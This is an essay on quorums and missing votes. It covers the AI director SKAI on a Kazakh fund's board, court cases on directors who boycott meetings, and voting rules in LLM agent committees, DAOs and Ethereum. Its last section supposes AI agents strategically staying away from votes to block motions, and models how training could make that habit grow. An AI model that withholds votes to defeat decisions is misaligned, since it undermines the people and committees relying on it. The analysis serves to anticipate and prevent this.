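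SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund has loaded it with board documents going back to 2008. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported at its first meeting, in October 2025, that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. Neither account gives a tally, so it is unclear whether SKAI voted with or against the people on the board.

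The fund's annual report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, lists SKAI as taking part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined. A single note attributes all the directors' absences to "objective reasons", including those of SKAI, Yerbolat Dossayev, a presidential aide who missed all three meetings after his election in December, and Luca Sutera, an independent director who missed two of 21.

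One missed meeting is not evidence of a strategy. It may not have been a meeting in the ordinary sense, because the board decided by absentee vote on 16 of 21 occasions that year. In an absentee vote, directors return written ballots, and a director can miss the vote because a ballot arrives late. If that happened to SKAI, whoever handled its ballot may have been at fault.

The directors themselves could check how SKAI voted and which vote it missed. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies*, which governs the fund's board except where a special law overrides it, requires the minutes of an in-person meeting to show how each director voted on each question. After an absentee vote, every director receives copies of the ballots.

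### Does SKAI count?

Kazakh law lets each company's charter set the quorum, but requires at least half the directors. An absentee vote is valid only if the ballots that arrive on time make a quorum. Under the same law, only individuals can be directors, and they cannot transfer their functions to anyone else.

The fund defends SKAI's election by citing a separate law on the fund, which describes its board as a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder, in this case the government. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that this provision establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The same law also keeps general company law in force wherever it has no rule of its own, and it has none on eligibility. If the fund's reading were right, the government could presumably also elect another company to the board, which ordinary Kazakh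 law doesn't allow.

Ospanov, who writes for a Kazakh law firm, has the stronger argument. Samruk-Kazyna itself says in *Board of Directors* that its criteria for choosing directors follow the general company law. The charter of the fund's railway company admits only individuals to the board, according to HKEX's *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, part of a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers SKAI's appointment a breach of national law.

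Official counts nevertheless include SKAI. The board had six members on 25 September, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). After Dossayev's election in December it had eight, according to KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025). The total reaches eight only if SKAI is counted as the other new member. Its status has since become more modest. Another part of the Hong Kong document, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis" and lists it separately from the four independent directors.

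SKAI has a seat on the list, but that doesn't settle whether it counts toward a quorum. Ospanov asks whether the fund would have to exclude SKAI's vote from the count and who would sign its ballots, but finds no answer in the statute. The table shows why this matters, assuming the charter sets the lowest quorum the law permits.

| How a court treats SKAI | Quorum with six people and SKAI (until 20 December 2025) | Quorum with seven people and SKAI (afterwards) |
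|---|---|---|
| As a full member | Four, who may be three people and SKAI | Four, who may be three people and SKAI |
| As no member at all | Three people | Four people |
| As a seat that nobody can validly fill | Four people | Four people |

In the bottom row, adding SKAI to a board of six makes a quorum harder to reach, because it enlarges the membership without adding anyone who can attend. A meeting of three people and SKAI in November 2025 would have been valid under the first two readings and void under the third.

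None of this affected the fund's decisions in 2025 unless its charter sets an unusually high quorum. Five people took part in all 21 meetings, and five is a majority of an eight-member board without counting SKAI.

If a quorum ever depended on SKAI, the law would give an absent director an advantage. Directors can challenge a decision in court for breaking the procedural rules only if they voted against it or did not take part, so a director who attends and votes yes loses that right. A shareholder can also sue, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision because SKAI took part.

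### Where directors must be people

Delaware, the legal home of 68% of the 500 largest American companies, requires every corporate director to be "a natural person". A quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, unless the company's own documents set a different figure, which cannot be lower than a third. An AI agent can prepare the papers or join the discussion, but it does not count toward the quorum, so disconnecting does not change the count.

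International Holding Company, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, stayed within that kind of limit when it created the post of "AI Observer" for a system called Aiden Insight. As an observer, the system has no vote to withhold, but Ospanov describes it as following board discussions live and offering analysis and recommendations.

In June 2026 Delaware announced a draft bill that goes much further than giving an AI system a board seat. It would create a type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that needs no directors, executives or employees. According to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), such a company would have a member, roughly equivalent to an owner, who provides the capital, and an AI agent that manages the business and signs contracts in the company's name. The bill is pending until the legislature returns in January 2027.

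State officials would decide which companies to admit to a 30-month trial. Each company would have to tell its business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity, and its AI would have to check every planned action against built-in limits. Supporters argue that business run by AI is coming anyway and needs a law designed for it. Critics call the new type of company a "solution in search of a problem", since people can already use AI inside ordinary companies.

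The bill would avoid the quorum question by replacing the board with a single manager, although that manager could still stop work by failing to act.

### The case for an artificial director

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposes keeping the board and adding AI agents to it as independent directors. Heminway (2026) reviews the article in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest. Li argues that all-human boards suffer from directors who put their own interests first, doubtful independence and uneven quality, and that an AI director could reduce all three problems. It would always be in a minority, and would have a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool".

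Li accepts that this would need new law. Legislatures would have to drop the natural-person rule, require some minimum number of human directors, fix the AI directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders bring claims against them. Courts would also need to decide what care and loyalty mean for software. Li would judge this partly by whether the people who built the system chose its data carefully, and whether the programmers and those who hired them were impartial.

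Critics could object that bias in the data would carry over into the votes, and that nobody could fully explain those votes. Human directors might defer to a system that only seems objective. Boards might lose moral judgment and a long-term view, or pay for something they don't need. Li anticipates all these objections and proposes safeguards, but Heminway is not persuaded to recommend an AI director to any board. She also asks how different Li's proposal is from what directors do now, which is to consult public AI tools not adapted to the work.

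A director who attends a meeting and consults a chatbot still counts as one person toward the quorum. An AI director adds a seat, so its absence could affect whether the board has a quorum even if it belonged to a small minority, as in the case of the three agents on the committee of nine.

Even if its programmers are impartial, an AI director may not be independent, because a company's managers may be able to switch it off, which they can't do to a human director. SKAI runs on a computer that belongs to a company in the fund's portfolio, and the board is supposed to supervise the fund's management. There is no evidence that anyone has misused this arrangement. But a manager who wanted a meeting to fail could, in principle, have SKAI disconnected, and its absence would look like an ordinary fault.

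### Can software make an absent person present?

A human director might also ask an AI agent with no seat of its own to stand in at a meeting. On 20 November 2026, in *Texas v. Blanche*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided a similar question about human proxies in Congress.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the House of Representatives let absent members authorise a colleague, by signed letter, to record their presence and cast their votes. In December 2022 it passed a large spending act by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Of those 427 members, 226 took part by proxy, which left 201 in the chamber. The House had 431 serving members, so a majority was 216. Representative Chip Roy asked how there could be a quorum, and the presiding officer replied that under the House's rules the proxies counted.

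Texas challenged two parts of the act: the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnant workers, and $20 million for a Department of Homeland Security pilot programme. The trial court found that Texas had standing to challenge only the pregnancy law. The federal government argued that courts could not question whether Congress had passed a bill once the presiding officers of both chambers had signed it, because the "enrolled-bill rule" treats those signatures as conclusive proof. It also argued that the Constitution permits presence by proxy. It could cite each chamber's power to make its own rules and the *Ballin* decision, which had let the House choose how to establish who was present. In August 2025 a three-judge panel of the appeals court had ruled 2–1 for the government.

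The full court reversed that result, with nine of its 17 judges joining the majority opinion. Wilson wrote that the enrolled-bill rule did not apply because nobody disputed the facts, and the House's own record listed the proxies. On the main question, the majority relied on the quorum clause's wording, context and original meaning, and on congressional practice since the founding. It read *Ballin* as requiring actual presence, and held that the House's freedom to make rules does not let it relax a constitutional limit. The same clause's power to compel absent members to attend would also be much less useful if a letter could make them present.

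Judge Haynes, dissenting, thought it inappropriate for the court to override the House in this area. The ruling meant the government could not enforce the pregnancy law against Texas, almost four years after the vote.

If a member of Congress cannot be present by sending a letter to a colleague, they are unlikely to be present by instructing software. But the ruling interprets one clause about Congress and does not bind company boards or private committees. It also does not settle the status of an agent that holds its own seat, because that agent would not be standing in for an absent member.

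Company law often reaches the same result for directors in a different way. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *In re Acadia Dairies* (1927) that directors cannot vote by proxy, and Kazakhstan forbids them to hand over their functions. Ospanov warns that a person who signs SKAI's ballots might be breaking that rule in reverse, because a human would be doing an artificial director's work.

Shareholders can usually send someone else to a meeting. Under Kazakhstan's company law, a shareholder's representative votes and counts toward the quorum of a general meeting. A shareholder's vote comes with the shares, whereas shareholders choose a director for that person's own judgment. A committee that wants to allow software stand-ins therefore has to decide whether its members are more like shareholders or directors. Its rules should separately state whether a stand-in can vote and whether it counts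 toward the quorum.

### Directors who stay away on purpose

Courts have dealt with boycotts by human directors mainly in companies where one or two people can stop a meeting. The best-known American case is *Gearing v. Kelly*, which New York's highest court decided in 1962. Radium Chemical Company had four directors and a quorum of three. One of them, Meacham, skipped a meeting in March 1961. One of the three directors who attended then resigned, and the other two elected a replacement.

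Meacham and her allies, who owned half of the company's stock, asked the court to cancel the election because two directors were not a quorum. The court accepted that she had stayed away to prevent a quorum, and refused because she could not rely on a defect she had caused. The ruling did not make two directors a quorum, and a shareholder who took no part in the boycott would have had a stronger claim.

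Delaware's Court of Chancery had applied the quorum requirement more strictly in 1957, in *Tomlinson v. Loew's*, a fight for control of the film company that owned MGM. Five directors attended a meeting that needed seven for a quorum, and they tried to fill two empty seats. The court held that they could not fill the seats without a quorum, even though the other faction had stayed away.

English courts have found ways to stop people from blocking a decision by staying away from a meeting. In *Re Copal Varnish* (1917), a director refused to attend board meetings so that the company could not approve a transfer of shares. The court ordered the company to register the transfer anyway. In *Re El Sombrero* (1958), a man with 90% of the shares wanted to remove the two directors, who owned the other 10%. Shareholders' meetings needed a quorum of two, so the directors stayed away. The court ordered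 a meeting with a quorum of one.

These decisions support a limited duty on directors not to stay away from a meeting as a tactic and then rely on the result. They do not establish that every missed meeting is a breach, and the judges did not need to fine anyone or compel them to attend. Legislatures have relied much more on penalties, as the walkouts in Texas and Oregon showed.

A director can also be liable for neglect, even without any plan to break a quorum. Lillian Pritchard, a director of a reinsurance broker, played almost no part in its business while her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's Supreme Court held her estate liable because she should have read the accounts and tried to stop her sons.

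Kazakh law requires directors to give notice if they will miss a meeting, and makes them liable for losses that their inaction causes. They escape liability for a harmful decision if they voted against it or missed the vote "for good reasons". Illness might be a good reason for a person, but if an AI system missed the vote, someone would have to show what had failed and who should have prevented it.

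### Who answers for a missing AI director?

SKAI cannot pay damages, and disqualification by a court would not punish it. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". The claim would have to be against a person or a company, and which one depends on why the vote went missing.

The operator is usually the best candidate to hold responsible for an AI agent's absence. Ospanov notes that people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and handle its ballots. If one of them forgets, that is an ordinary human failure. If the operator tells the agent to stay away, the case resembles *Gearing*, and a court could refuse to let the operator benefit from the missing quorum. The court could rely on the operator's instruction without deciding whether software can have intentions.

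*Gearing* is less helpful if the agent worked out for itself that its absence would defeat a motion. The operator might not have known, and could then in good conscience ask a court to cancel the decision. Pritchard would be the better comparison, because an operator who sees an agent repeatedly miss close votes and does nothing has neglected a duty to supervise it, whatever the agent's reasons.

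A developer might be responsible if a fault in the model caused the absence, for example if the model returned a ballot that the board's software could not read. The company that hosts the system might have to pay for an outage if its contract covers one. But neither would normally know that a board was one member short for a particular meeting, and it would be hard to prove what a failed meeting had cost.

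Whoever appointed the AI director has the most power to correct the problem. Kazakhstan's government can end SKAI's term early, as it can any director's. Shareholders don't usually have to pay for a director's failures, so this power doesn't by itself make the government liable. A sensible appointment would name the operator and a person who must explain each absence, and would set a deadline for reconnecting the system.

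Li's proposal would let shareholders sue the artificial director, but a judgment against software is worth little unless insurance or some other source of money can pay it. She builds on an older idea that may work better. In 2014 the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed letting companies supply board services in place of individual directors. If such a company used an AI agent to fill the role, the company would hold the appointment and have to answer for a missed vote from its own assets. The natural-person rule is an obstacle to this too.

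Delaware's draft bill would give less protection. Fasken lists only a few situations in which the member of an Artificial Intelligence Company would lose limited liability, including failing to keep it adequately funded and using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. If the AI manager stopped responding and the member had done none of these things, a customer with a loss could probably claim only against whatever money the company had left.

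## What do software voting systems do with a missing vote?

Programmers of voting software must decide in advance how to count a missing vote and what happens if too few votes arrive, because the software has to apply a rule at once. People can argue about what a director's absence meant after the meeting. The rules programmers choose vary widely, and under some of them an opponent of a proposal gains by not voting.

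### Committees that answer questions

Developers often put the same question to several language models, or to several copies of one, and take the most common answer. These votes usually have no status quo that an agent could protect by abstaining. If too few agents agree, the group gives no answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a voting rule for groups of five. The group answers when at least t members give the same answer, with t set to three, four or five. If the software cannot read a member's reply, that member casts no vote, but t stays the same.

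Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Losing one vote then has the following effect.

| Matching answers needed | Questions answered if all five vote | Share of those answers that are right | Questions answered if one is silent | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 65% | 73% |
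| 4 | 42% | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 9% | 88% | 0% | – |

When one member is silent, the group answers less often, but its answers are a little more reliable. That may be useful in a hospital, where a doctor can review the unanswered questions. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, tested the effect of withholding answers with 50 copies of Meta's Llama 3 model. As they raised the number of matching answers required, the share of correct answers among those the group gave rose from 61% to 88% on multiplication problems. They also prove that a higher threshold can never increase the number of questions a group gets right, so the improvement comes entirely from withholding more wrong answers than right ones.

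In the multiplication test, the researchers counted only replies that contained a single whole number. A copy that showed its working lost its vote, even if it had the right answer.

Unusable replies can be common. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) reports how often ten models failed to produce a vote. On multiple-choice questions the rate ranged from zero to 10.6%, mostly because a model reached its length limit while still reasoning. On a set of forensic questions, the same models left between 25% and 97% unanswered. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate on the forensic questions, but it failed to vote on only 1.4% of the multiple-choice questions. A low rate of missing votes on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

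Some systems save time by not collecting every vote. *EMS* (2026) describes a method that asks agents one after another and stops once the majority is settled. On a committee of nine, if the first five agents agree, the method never asks the other four.

In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Aegean, a system that cancels agents that are still working once enough others have agreed for long enough. Waiting for every agent is slow. On problems from a mathematics competition, the slowest of three models took 371 seconds per round on average, while the fastest took six. Aegean cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of the alternatives.

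If an Aegean agent crashes or takes too long, the software marks it as non-participating and continues, provided enough healthy agents remain to reach the required agreement. If too few remain, the software starts again or passes the leading answer to a fresh group of agents. This works well for crashes, the only failures the design allows for. Ruan and colleagues assume that an agent follows the rules until it stops responding, so they do not consider an agent that deliberately stops responding to get a fresh group.

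### Ties and default answers

Agents can also discuss a question before they vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama 3 agents different expert roles and compared seven ways of reaching a decision. Voting beat consensus by an average of 13 percentage points on reasoning tasks but lost by about three points on knowledge tests. When a vote was tied, the agents held another round of discussion.

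One method, approval voting, let each agent approve as many answers as it liked. It failed to produce a decision 59% of the time, because the agents often approved everything. An agent that approves every answer has voted, but it affects the result no more than an absent agent does.

If the agents are still tied when the rounds run out, the software defaults to the answer of the agent it listed first, according to Kaesberg's (2024) thesis on the same experiments, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. This gives the first agent an advantage. With three agents, the second and third can outvote the first by two to one if they prefer the same answer. If one of them is silent, the vote is tied at one each, and the first agent wins if the tie lasts.

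A failed vote has a different result in systems where one agent, the leader, proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the proposal misses its quorum, the vote starts again with a new leader. Opponents can therefore get a different proposal by not voting, though this takes another round. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) avoids this by having a second group of agents score every answer and choosing the best. An agent that sends no answer removes only its own answer from consideration. On 100 test questions, this method got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority. The comparison favors Jo's method because the two lower figures are based on the assumption that the leader always proposes a fairly poor answer.

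### Committees that approve actions

A missing vote matters more when agents decide whether something should happen. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a committee of AI agents that reviews changes to cloud computing systems, such as opening a firewall or deleting backups. In tests on simulated changes, a single agent approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, and the committee approved 0.3%.

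Each reviewer must approve or reject and cannot abstain. The software multiplies each approval by the reviewer's authority and by a score for how far its judgment can be trusted, then adds the results. A change goes ahead only if the total reaches a threshold, which is higher for riskier changes. Some reviewers, such as a security specialist, can also veto a change by rejecting it with high confidence.

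The rule also requires a valid signature from every reviewer that the software selected. As written, this lets a reviewer without a veto block a change by not voting, even when voting no would not block it. Suppose there are five reviewers without vetoes, each approval is worth 0.9 and the threshold is 3. Four approvals are worth 3.6, so the change goes ahead even if the fifth reviewer rejects it. If the fifth reviewer sends nothing, a signature is missing and the change cannot go ahead.

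This is a participation quorum of 100%. It makes sense as a security measure because it stops an attacker from collecting signatures only from reviewers that are easy to fool. But it also lets one crashed reviewer hold up an urgent repair.

### Why ten agents can lose three but not four

Engineers dealt with missing votes long before language models, in systems where several computers hold copies of the same record and must agree on every change even if some of them crash or send false messages. A member that may do anything, including lie or stay silent, is called Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that n members, f of them Byzantine, can reach agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1.

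The standard design has exactly 3f + 1 members and requires 2f + 1 of them to approve a decision. With ten members, f is three and the quorum is seven. Two requirements lead to that number:

- The group must be able to act when all three Byzantine members are silent. That leaves seven, so the quorum cannot be more than seven.
- The group must never approve two conflicting decisions. Any two sets of seven members out of ten have at least four in common. At most three of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and an honest member never signs both decisions.

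A quorum of six would fail the second requirement. Two sets of six might have only two members in common, and if those two were Byzantine, they could sign both decisions. With nine members, no quorum is safe, because the group could not wait for more than six, and two sets of six might share only the three Byzantine members.

If three of the ten members stop responding, the other seven can still act, but only if they all agree. If four stop responding, nothing passes until one of them returns. The software does not lower the quorum, because the missing members may still be running and voting on the other side of a broken connection.

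Only approvals count toward the seven, so this is an approval quorum, and an opponent gains nothing by disappearing.

Ordinary failures can be enough to stop such a group. If each of ten agents independently fails to vote 10.6% of the time, the highest failure rate for multiple-choice questions in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, four or more agents will miss 1.6% of votes. At 25%, the lowest failure rate for the forensic questions, four or more will miss about 23% of votes.

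### Agents that fail to agree

The mathematics shows what is possible if honest members follow a suitable procedure exactly, but language models may not do so. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained them and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement.

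Even with no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in a valid agreement, and most failures were timeouts. The success rate was 47% for groups of four and 33% for groups of 16. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67% of its games, compared with 16% for the smaller model. Both models are small by current standards, so these rates may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

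Whatever the model, a missing vote has the same effect as a vote to continue, because stopping requires two thirds of all agents. When four saboteurs were added to eight honest agents, stopping took eight votes out of 12. If the saboteurs refused to vote to stop, every honest agent had to do so in the same round.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures in groups with fewer Byzantine members than the theoretical limit. Supplementing the agents' judgment with a classical filter restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other. Such filters discard extreme values before an agent updates its own. The result suggests developers should leave the counting to ordinary software and use language models only to form opinions.

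### When the software reports an abort

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. If the most popular verdict has fewer than 2f + 1 votes, the software aborts and reports that the verdict was below quorum. It reports a different reason if enough agents agreed but too few signed the result. Someone reading the record can therefore tell whether the committee was divided or signatures were missing.

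The main tests used ten agents but assumed only two Byzantine ones, so the quorum was five. Each round also needed proposals from at least eight agents. Three silent agents could therefore stop a round even if the other seven agreed.

A quorum of five out of ten lets two opposing verdicts both qualify. Xu and Ounis found that attackers could exploit this. In one test, the eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient", and both Byzantine agents voted for "support". The vote tied at five each, and the tie-break rule favoured "support", so the software certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

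Xu and Ounis repair this by aborting unless the leading verdict is ahead by at least one vote. This deals with the tie, but a missing vote can still produce the wrong verdict. If one of the five honest agents on the winning side had failed to reply, "support" would have led by five to four, met the quorum and passed the repaired test. Xu and Ounis prove that a lead of more than f votes, here at least three, guarantees the verdict favoured by most of the honest agents whose votes arrive. They chose the weaker test because the stronger one would make the group abort more often.

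### Honest agents that are wrong or unsure

In the classical theory, an honest member is also correct, since it only has to check a calculation. An AI agent, however, can follow every voting rule and still approve something harmful. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) calls a quorum of such agents an honest quorum.

They add two quantities to the classical ones. Let e be the largest number of honest agents likely to approve the same bad proposal. Let u be the largest number likely to give no usable approval to a good one, whether because they abstain, time out, send an unreadable reply or wrongly vote no. With N agents, a quorum of q must then satisfy three conditions:

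q > f + e, so that a bad proposal cannot pass

2q − N > f, so that two conflicting proposals cannot both pass

q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good proposal can pass.

The last two conditions can both hold only if N > 3f + 2u. A committee therefore needs more members to tolerate honest silence, just as it does to tolerate Byzantine members. For ten agents and the smallest quorum that rules out conflicting decisions, the conditions give these limits.

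| Byzantine agents allowed for | Quorum | Honest agents that may give no usable approval | Honest agents that may approve a bad proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The bottom row shows the standard design, in which a single honest abstention blocks a good proposal if three Byzantine agents stay silent. A committee that wants its agents to abstain when they are unsure has to plan for fewer Byzantine members or recruit more agents.

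Adding agents helps only if they fail separately. He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for a committee of seven, one of them Byzantine. If all seven are copies of one model, up to five of the other six might approve the same bad proposal, and up to two might give no usable approval. The Byzantine agent can also approve a bad proposal or withhold approval from a good one. Blocking bad proposals therefore requires a quorum of seven, but good ones are guaranteed to pass only if the quorum is four or less, so no quorum works. For a committee of mixed models, they assume that at most two would approve the same bad proposal and at most one would give no usable approval, and a quorum of five works. They have not measured these quantities on real agents, so the size of the benefit from mixing models is unknown.

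If a proposal gets too few approvals, the software does not carry it out and may refer it to a person. He and Yu stress that the software should not treat the proposal as bad for that reason. The control system thus applies Flater's distinction between losing a vote and missing a quorum.

### Votes with tokens

In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), members vote with tokens and software carries out their decisions. Members with more tokens have more votes, and any member may choose not to vote. A proposal that misses its quorum fails. The rules are in a published program called a smart contract, so anyone can read exactly how votes are counted.

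Three widely used contracts treat the quorum differently. Governor Bravo, written for the lending service Compound, counts only yes votes toward it. The standard counting module in OpenZeppelin's Governor, a library that many DAOs build on, counts yes votes and abstentions. Aragon's TokenVoting contract counts yes votes, no votes and abstentions toward a minimum participation. Under the first two contracts, a proposal also needs more yes votes than no votes. Under Aragon's, yes votes must exceed a set share of the combined yes and no votes.

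Suppose the quorum is 100,000 tokens and Aragon's required share is 50%. A proposal has 75,000 votes for, 4,000 against and 16,000 abstentions. One holder with 10,000 tokens has not yet voted.

| Contract | The holder stays away | The holder votes no | The holder abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Bravo | Fails (75,000 count) | Fails (75,000) | Fails (75,000) |
| OpenZeppelin Governor | Fails (91,000) | Fails (91,000) | Passes (101,000) |
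| Aragon TokenVoting | Fails (95,000) | Passes (105,000) | Passes (105,000) |

Under Aragon's rule, the holder's no vote completes the quorum and the proposal passes by 75,000 to 14,000, so an opponent would have done better not to vote. Under OpenZeppelin's rule, a no vote cannot help the proposal pass, but an abstention can. An AI agent that abstains because it cannot judge a proposal may think it is leaving the decision to others when it is supplying the last tokens the supporters need for a quorum. An abstention has no effect on the result only under Governor Bravo.

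An agent that follows the same instruction, "abstain if unsure", in three DAOs could therefore affect the vote in two of them. Whoever writes the instruction needs to know which contract each DAO uses.

Many token holders assign their votes to a delegate, who may be a person or an AI agent, so one absent delegate can leave many votes uncast. If 500 people have each assigned 100 votes to an agent that then goes offline, 50,000 votes are missing. The holders cannot easily step in, because all three contracts fix each account's voting power at the start of a vote. Someone who notices the problem halfway through can take back their votes in time for the next proposal, but not for the current one.

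### Shrinking the stake of silent voters

Ethereum, the blockchain on which many DAOs run, reduces the voting weight of members who stay silent for a long time. Its voters, called validators, each deposit some of the network's currency as a stake and vote on which transactions to record. A record becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it, so nothing can become final if validators with more than a third of the stake don't vote.

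After four voting periods without a final record, about 26 minutes, a penalty called the inactivity leak begins. Silent validators lose a growing fraction of their stake in each period, while validators that keep voting lose nothing. Under the settings that Ethereum adopted in 2022, the share of its stake that a silent validator still has after t periods is approximately

exp(−t² / 2²⁵).

Suppose validators with 60% of the stake are voting and those with 40% are silent. The voting validators will hold two thirds of the remaining stake once the silent validators have lost a quarter of theirs, shrinking it from 40 points to 30. By the formula, this takes about 3,100 periods, or 14 days.

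| Stake still voting at the start | Loss for silent validators before records become final again | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7% | 7 days |
| 60% | 25% | 14 days |
| 55% | 39% | 18 days |
| 50% | 50% | About 3 weeks |

The quorum stays at two thirds, but the total it applies to gradually shrinks, as if a committee were removing absent members from its list. A boycott can therefore delay a decision for days or weeks, at the boycotters' expense, but cannot block it permanently.

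The penalty is the same whatever the reason for a validator's silence. In May 2023 a software fault took so many validators offline that the leak began for the first time on the main network. It ended within about an hour, so the losses were tiny. Because the penalty starts gradually, it protects validators from short outages like this one without anyone having to judge their motives.

The leak is also less safe than a fixed quorum. If a broken connection split the validators into equal halves, each half would see the other as silent and shrink the other's stake in its own copy of the record. After about three weeks, both could reach two thirds and finalize conflicting records. Ethereum's designers accept that risk because a split lasting three weeks is unlikely and people would have time to repair it. A committee of AI agents that votes every few seconds would need a much faster leak to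 keep working, and a much shorter break in communication could then lead to conflicting final decisions.

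## Could AI agents learn to win by not voting?

An AI agent could start withholding votes strategically in three ways. Its operator could tell it to stay away. The agent could read the rules and work out that being absent would help it win. Or a developer could train it on the results of votes, and it could learn to stay away without anyone intending it.

An agent needs the least ability when its operator tells it to miss a vote. It has to be able to stay absent, but it doesn't need to know what a quorum is. The operator works out how many absences are needed, and must control enough agents to bring attendance below the quorum.

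An agent that works out the tactic itself needs much more. It has to know the quorum, predict who will attend and expect the other opponents to stay away too. It also needs a goal that depends on the result, such as keeping the current hosting company, and no overriding instruction to vote every time. The arithmetic is easy on a small committee, because if four opponents can each attend or stay away, the agent has only 16 combinations to check, but it can be much harder in general. *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (2026) studies elections in which people vote one after another, see all the earlier ballots and can abstain to save a small cost. It reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a version with restricted ballots, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

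Training can teach agents to win by not voting even if they don't understand the rules. But the agents must sometimes miss votes during training, their reward must depend on what the committee decides, and they must be absent at the same time often enough for the reward to reinforce their absences.

### How training could create the habit

In a hypothetical committee of nine with a quorum of six, five members support every motion and always attend. The other four are AI agents that oppose every motion. If at least one agent attends, the committee has a quorum and the motion passes, so the agents can block it only if all four stay away.

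Suppose that early in training each agent misses one vote in ten at random. If the agents do so independently, all four are absent with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 votes. A committee that votes weekly would see this about once every 192 years, although a simulation could run 10,000 votes quickly. If a single random draw instead determines whether all four agents miss a vote, they are all absent once in ten votes.

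Copies of one model can come close to sharing a random draw without any contact. If the model skips one motion in ten because of something in the text, such as an unusual format, rather than by chance, all four copies skip the same motions because they read the same text. At the same skip rate, if the copies share a draw in only 1% of votes and act independently in the rest, all four are absent together about 11 times as often as they would be under full independence.

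Joint absences matter so much because one agent's absence blocks the motion only if the other three are also absent. Suppose a blocked motion is worth 1 to each agent, and each agent stays away independently with probability p. The other three are then all absent with probability p³.

| Absence rate p | Chance that all four are absent (p⁴) | Average gain to one agent from staying away (p³) |
|---|---|---|
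| 10% | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.008 |
| 30% | 0.81% | 0.027 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.125 |
| 70% | 24% | 0.343 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.729 |

A common training method, the policy gradient, makes an action more likely when it earns more than the alternative. In its simplest form, each vote changes p on average by an amount proportional to

p²(1 − p)²(p³ − r),

where r is a reward for attending, on the same scale as the value of a blocked motion. The factor p²(1 − p)² is small when an agent nearly always does the same thing, because it then has few chances to compare the two choices.

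If agents get no reward for attending, the habit of staying away always grows, but very slowly at first. About 91% of the training that raises p from 10% to 90% is used to reach 20%. A developer who checked the agents during that time would see little cause for concern. If the agents share a draw, every absence blocks the motion, so p³ in the formula becomes 1, and raising p from 10% to 90% takes less than 1% as much training.

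A reward for attending prevents the habit if r is greater than p³. For independent agents that miss 10% of votes, a reward above 0.001, or a thousandth of the value of a blocked motion, is enough. But a reward that works at one starting absence rate can fail at a higher one. With r = 0.01, agents that initially miss fewer than about 22% of votes learn to attend, and agents that miss more learn to boycott. Only a reward above 1 rules out a boycott at every starting absence rate, because attending is then worth more even when the other three are certain to stay away.

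Agents that share a draw need a reward above 1 from the beginning. If they share a draw in only 1% of votes, the reward needed at an absence rate of 10% rises from 0.001 to 0.011. A small attendance reward is therefore a good safeguard for agents that fail separately but a poor one for copies that behave alike.

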